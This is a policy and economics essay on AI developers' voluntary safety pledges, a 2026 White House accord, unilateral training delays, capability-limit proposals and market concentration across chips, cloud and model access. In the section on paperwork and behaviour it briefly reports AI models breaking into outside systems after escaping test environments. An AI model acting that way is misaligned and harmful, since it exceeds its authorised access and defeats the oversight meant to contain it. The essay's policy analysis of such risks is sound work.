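Several frameworks let a company relax its limits if competitors are less careful. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. In that case, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

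Under a similar clause in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

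These clauses make some sense, because if one model already gives the public instructions for a biological weapon, keeping a second one off the market prevents little further harm. But they also let the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. The clauses might encourage rivals to sign pledges, since developers in Han and colleagues' race model sign partly because signatories act recklessly toward those that refuse. That threat only works, though, on a rival that would prefer everyone to be careful.

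By 2026 Anthropic had made competitors' behaviour central to its policy. TIME reported that under the version adopted that February, the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A developer in second place would never have to delay under such a rule, and neither would two nearly level developers if each believed the other was ahead.

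In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". The criticism is fair if one developer is certain to refuse. Otherwise, a developer risks little by making a conditional offer, and the offer could help developers discover that they all want to slow down.

### The White House accord

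On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the signatories. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the terms, which consist of four layers of control:

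1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

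Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty or penalty and no federal agency supervises it, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. The companies accept in the text that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

On December 3, the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

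| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

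There is no deadline for the auditors' findings, so a company could meet all the December deadlines by making appointments and an announcement, before any outsider has examined a model. Gan's race model suggests that even good audits would leave the incentive to hurry unchanged.

The dates correct one weakness of the 2023 commitments, because anyone can tell whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. Wang and colleagues also recommended that companies publish evidence of how they keep their promises, but under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results.

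Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord may be easier to enforce than it looks, because the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that breaks a public promise. This would be easiest for a factual claim, such as having hired an auditor, since a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove.

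Politics may also get in the way of enforcement. Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the AI task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He therefore meets the companies to agree on their promises and could also decide whether to act when they break them.

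The government has a separate voluntary scheme for reviewing leading models, based on an executive order of June 2. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the White House to publish the scheme's terms, which were still confidential in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether companies are keeping to the terms while they remain secret.

### Developers that slowed down alone

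Developers have also restrained themselves without a joint agreement. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. That month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

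At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted it and that it would continue if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes other measures Anthropic added. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. For 14 days after training a new leading model, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, so the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

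Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can verify the new one, and that the company alone decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. But the blog post also gives the best evidence that the delay is real. In a prospectus filed on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed that it had recently decided to delay training a new model by more than a month. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way.

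The AI Futures Project, in Lifland's response to Amodei's essay, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. Part of the difference may be due to Anthropic's smaller research projects, which continue during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, and no outsider can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without the delay.

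Investors didn't appear to punish Anthropic for slowing down. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the delay.

### A shared limit, and how to measure it

OpenAI complained that a developer that slows down alone can't know whether its rivals are being as careful. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says the conditions for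 passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Pachocki had suggested a yardstick a week earlier, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

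perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For a text of two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, perplexity is 4, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better.

A model's perplexity depends on how it splits up text. Suppose models A and B give a page the same probability, so they predict it equally well. Model A splits the page into 500 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. Model B splits it into 400 and has a perplexity of about 5.7, because it spreads the same uncertainty over fewer tokens. To compare their scores, developers would need to agree on a common unit and text, and keep that text out of their training data.

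Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare across developers and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That could make a model much more capable with little change in how well it predicts text, so it would stay within the limit.

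More importantly, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Under their proposal, developers would set the standard together, which could expose them to the same competition-law objections as any joint limit on output.

Amodei proposes a law that would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignores it could endanger the public.

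### The case for promises

Voluntary commitments are quick to make and easy to revise. The accord's signatories set their first deadlines 65 days after signing, while Duball describes Congress as deadlocked over AI. Wildeford argues that it is hard to write good rules in advance for a technology even its developers don't fully understand. Companies can test a practice before it becomes law, as airlines did with safety standards that the US government later adopted.

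California has already made AI safety frameworks a legal requirement for large developers. SB 53, passed in September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, requires them to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the way California applies the law will influence AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Companies still write their own frameworks, so a cautious developer may be legally bound to do more than a careless one. The fine is also small compared with what a developer could gain by releasing a leading model early.

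Promises can have legal consequences even without a new law. Courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that if a pledged safety practice becomes common, skipping it can therefore count against a company. This also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Critics answer that a company can abandon a promise as soon as it becomes expensive. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated world. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race will reduce the risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supports state laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices but concludes that transparency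 alone is no longer enough.

### Paperwork and behaviour

OpenAI scored highest in the study by Wang and colleagues but later had the best-known accident, when its models broke into Hugging Face. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the models' security months earlier. The scores covered evidence only up to 2024, so they don't contradict the report, but they show that a published safety process reveals little about what managers do when staff raise concerns.

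Other signatories have had similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. The companies' willingness to report these incidents is an improvement, but their promises to control and test their models did not prevent the incidents.

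Delaying a release is stronger evidence of changed behaviour than publishing a document, because the developer gives something up. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a developer that keeps a model from customers can still use it to build the next one, a gap the new 14-day rule is meant to close. The known delays also come from only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

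A delay can serve the company as well as the public. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it postponed the training run to better protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic would lose its lead if the weights were stolen, so a developer with no concern for outsiders might have made the same choice. Self-interest explains less well why Anthropic would move capability leaders to alignment work, so that transfer is better evidence of a change in priorities, as long as the staff stay there once training resumes.

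## How concentrated is AI development?

AI developers compete with companies they depend on. They rent computing power from cloud companies, which use chips from a few designers, and they sell access to their models to businesses that build products on them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started with 36 large model providers and found links between about 9,700 organisations. Some companies work in every layer. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out, trains models and sells finished products.

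The effective number of sellers makes it possible to compare unequal market shares with models of equal companies. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each company's market share. Two companies with half the market each give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, the result is about 1.2, so the market is almost a monopoly.

### Chips and cloud computing

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI computing power that major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. AMD, Amazon and Huawei are the other main designers. The Straits Times' *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* puts Nvidia's share of the market for high-end data-centre chips at around 80%. Part of the difference may be that Google has kept most of its chips for its own data centres,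 so sales figures don't include them.

Nvidia's lead may shrink. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading developers has fallen to 39%, from over 80% in 2023–2025. But buyers that switch to another chip designer still depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals.

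Cloud computing is less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Oracle and Alibaba followed with 4% each, and that Amazon lost three percentage points in a year. Only about a third of this revenue comes from AI services, so the shares for AI alone may differ. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that specialised AI clouds had 5% of the whole market early in the year and a much larger share of the market's AI segments.

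Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Training the most capable models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceX's xAI 0.62 million. The order is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The estimates include the computing used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

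All five developers or their parent companies signed the White House accord, so it covers most American training of leading models. But the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, which leaves plenty for a newcomer with enough money to rent it.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which both train competing models. These suppliers can see roughly how much computing power Anthropic buys, so they would be well placed to notice if it broke a pledge to slow down, and they could refuse to sell it more. But they earn money when Anthropic expands, so they also have a reason to keep selling.

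### Selling access and finished products

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports the firm's estimates of each developer's share of business spending on direct access to language models. Anthropic has 55%, up from 40% a year earlier; OpenAI has 31%, up from 27%; and Google has 9%, down from 21%.

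Anthropic also leads in other data. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026) reports that it received 65.1% of July 2026 spending through Vercel's AI Gateway, which routes requests to different models. Its lead in customer numbers is much smaller. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses payment records from the finance company Ramp, which show 42.4% of businesses paying Anthropic and 39.5% paying OpenAI.

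Businesses spend more on coding assistants than on any other kind of AI product. Two companies share 70% of this $34 billion market, and one is far ahead of the other (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

| Layer | Largest companies and their shares | What the shares measure | Effective number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% | AI computing power shipped, April–June 2026 | About 2.2 |
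| Cloud | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | All cloud infrastructure revenue, July–September 2026 | About 7 |
| Training leading models | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, xAI 10% | Computing power used by these five, December 2025 | About 4.5 |
| Access to models | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Business spending, September 2026 | About 2.5 |
| Coding products | Two companies, 70% together | Business spending, 2026 | Between 2 and 4 |

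Because developers' shares are so unequal, no single levy rate suits them all, and the right rates depend on how the industry's harm is divided among them. Anthropic would bear the largest share of the harm and need the lowest rate if harm were divided in proportion to sales, and OpenAI would if it were divided in proportion to computing power.

### How long does a lead last?

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that AI markets may become more concentrated. Training a leading model is very expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer with more customers needs less from each to cover its training costs. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 10 million customers needs $1,000 from each, while one with 2 million needs $5,000. Korinek and Vipra warn that one company could come to dominate the market, and that companies could extend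 their power by owning several layers of the AI supply chain.

Evidence on the models themselves shows much more competition. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks which developers offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and developers stay on it for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

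These eight developers don't all compete to build the most capable model, because a cheap, less capable model can also be the best available at its price. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three or perhaps four companies at the leading edge: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and possibly xAI. They still reject the prediction of monopoly, because they think rivals can cheaply match a leading model about six months later. They also think user data matters less now that developers train models on practice problems in virtual environments, so having more customers no longer guarantees a better model.

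Spending has become more concentrated even though technical leads are short. In the Menlo estimates, the effective number of sellers of model access fell from about 3.5 to 2.5 in a year. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find that the leading models change often but that most companies use mainly one model. One reason, according to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, is that a business learns how to get good results from one model and would have to relearn some of this after switching.

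The value of being first affects how hard developers race. Gan's model gives the winner a prize worth half the industry's total value. If the prize were only a tenth, the hurdle for three developers to accept another month of delay would fall from 8.3% to about 2.3%. Leads that last a few months suggest a smaller prize than Gan assumes, but AI that helps build its successor could make leads last longer. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

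### Rivals that a national rule would miss

Some rivals beyond the reach of an American pledge or levy develop open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. 岳 reports that Chinese models receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models, and that Moonshot's Kimi alone receives 61% of that spending. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open-weight model, receives 7%. Xu and colleagues note that Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

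Goldstein and Salib's six-month gap is between models that the public can use. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months in 2026, so open-weight models are probably more than six months behind the best private ones.

Open-weight models account for 19% of the tokens that American businesses use but only 4% of the spending, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Most use goes to closed models even though they cost five times as much, which suggests that a small levy on them wouldn't drive most buyers away. A 10% levy would raise their average price to $0.77. Buyers whose work an open-weight model can do almost as well would be the most likely to switch.

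Businesses also use open-weight models alongside closed ones more often than in place of them. According to Econ Lab, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms that offer many models, including open-weight ones, and 96.4% of those platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

US chip controls limit how fast Chinese developers can catch up. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. They also rent American chips in overseas data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. NDTV Profit reports that the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict such rentals.

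Sales of older chips to China are also uncertain. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of its Hopper data-centre products there in the quarter that ended on October 25, but that the company's next forecast includes no such revenue. Tighter controls would give American developers more time to slow down before Chinese rivals overtook them.

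### Do developers earn any rent?

The leading independent developers earn little or no operating profit. Anthropic earned $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 8%. In the third quarter it lost $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs that year were payments to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and one of its investors.

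Suppliers of computing power do much better. Qian (2026), in *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*, gives third-quarter operating margins of 38.7% for Amazon's cloud business and 36.2% for Google's. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, before research and other overheads. Some of these profits pay for past investment and risk, but the margins suggest that much of the industry's rent goes to these suppliers.

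A developer can earn rent and still report an operating loss, because its accounts combine income from the current model with spending on the next one. Suppose a model cost $5 billion to train last year and brings in $8 billion more than it costs to run this year. The model has earned a $3 billion surplus, but if the developer also spends $10 billion this year training a successor, it reports a $2 billion loss. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing, but Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

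Prices give mixed evidence about competition. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. These declines are consistent with strong competition, but they could also reflect falling costs. Anthropic's models accounted for 65.1% of spending on Vercel's gateway but only 30% of the tokens, so their average price per token was about 4.4 times that of the other developers' models combined. Part of that difference reflects the higher cost of running larger models, but it also suggests that developers of the best models can charge somewhat more than they could under full competition.

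The chip shortage lets chip owners take part of that rent. Kress also said that customers renewing contracts for older Nvidia chips were paying up to twice the original rate. Suppose the tokens from an hour of chip time sell for $10, a developer's other costs are $2, and competition for scarce chips has pushed the hourly rental price to $8. With a $1 levy on those tokens, the developer could pay at most $7 for the chip. If the chips stayed in use, buyers would get the same number of tokens at the same price, and the chip owner would bear the levy. Developers might also move some chips from serving customers to research, which a levy on sales doesn't cover.

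A joint pledge to use less computing power would lower demand for chips, and so could move profit from chip owners to developers. Developers would benefit less if they had already signed long contracts. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. A developer with such large commitments can lose a great deal by slowing down, even if it earns no economic rent today.

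A tax on developers' windfall profits would therefore have raised little by late 2026, much less than a tax on profits across all layers. A levy on tokens would raise money even if developers made no profit, and would reduce use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price rise cuts use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so a levy that raised prices by 10% would cut use by roughly 10%.

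### Which model fits which layer?

One company can face several kinds of competition at once. Anthropic races to train more capable models, charges a premium for its best ones and competes with dozens of developers for simple tasks. In the table, the rows on access matter most for everyday errors and misuse, and the row on training matters most for the risk of a catastrophe.

| Layer | Closest model | Confidence | What would change the match |
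|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One dominant seller with a strong rival | High for 2026 | Nvidia's share of computing power shipped falls below half |
| Cloud | A few rivals that choose how much capacity to build, as in a Cournot market | Moderate, because the published shares cover all cloud services | Rental prices fall sharply as new data centres open |
| Training leading models | A race between three to five developers | High for the number of developers, low for the size of the prize | Leads last for years instead of months, or open-weight models catch up |
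| Access to the best models | Two or three rivals with different products | Moderate, because the main estimates come from an investor in Anthropic | Anthropic's price premium disappears, or its share of spending keeps rising |
| Access to older or simpler models | A crowded market | High | Developers stop releasing open-weight models, or chip controls leave them much further behind |
| Products | Two leaders in coding, and probably more competition in smaller markets | Low, because few figures cover products other than coding assistants | Businesses start to switch assistants often, or model developers favour their own products |
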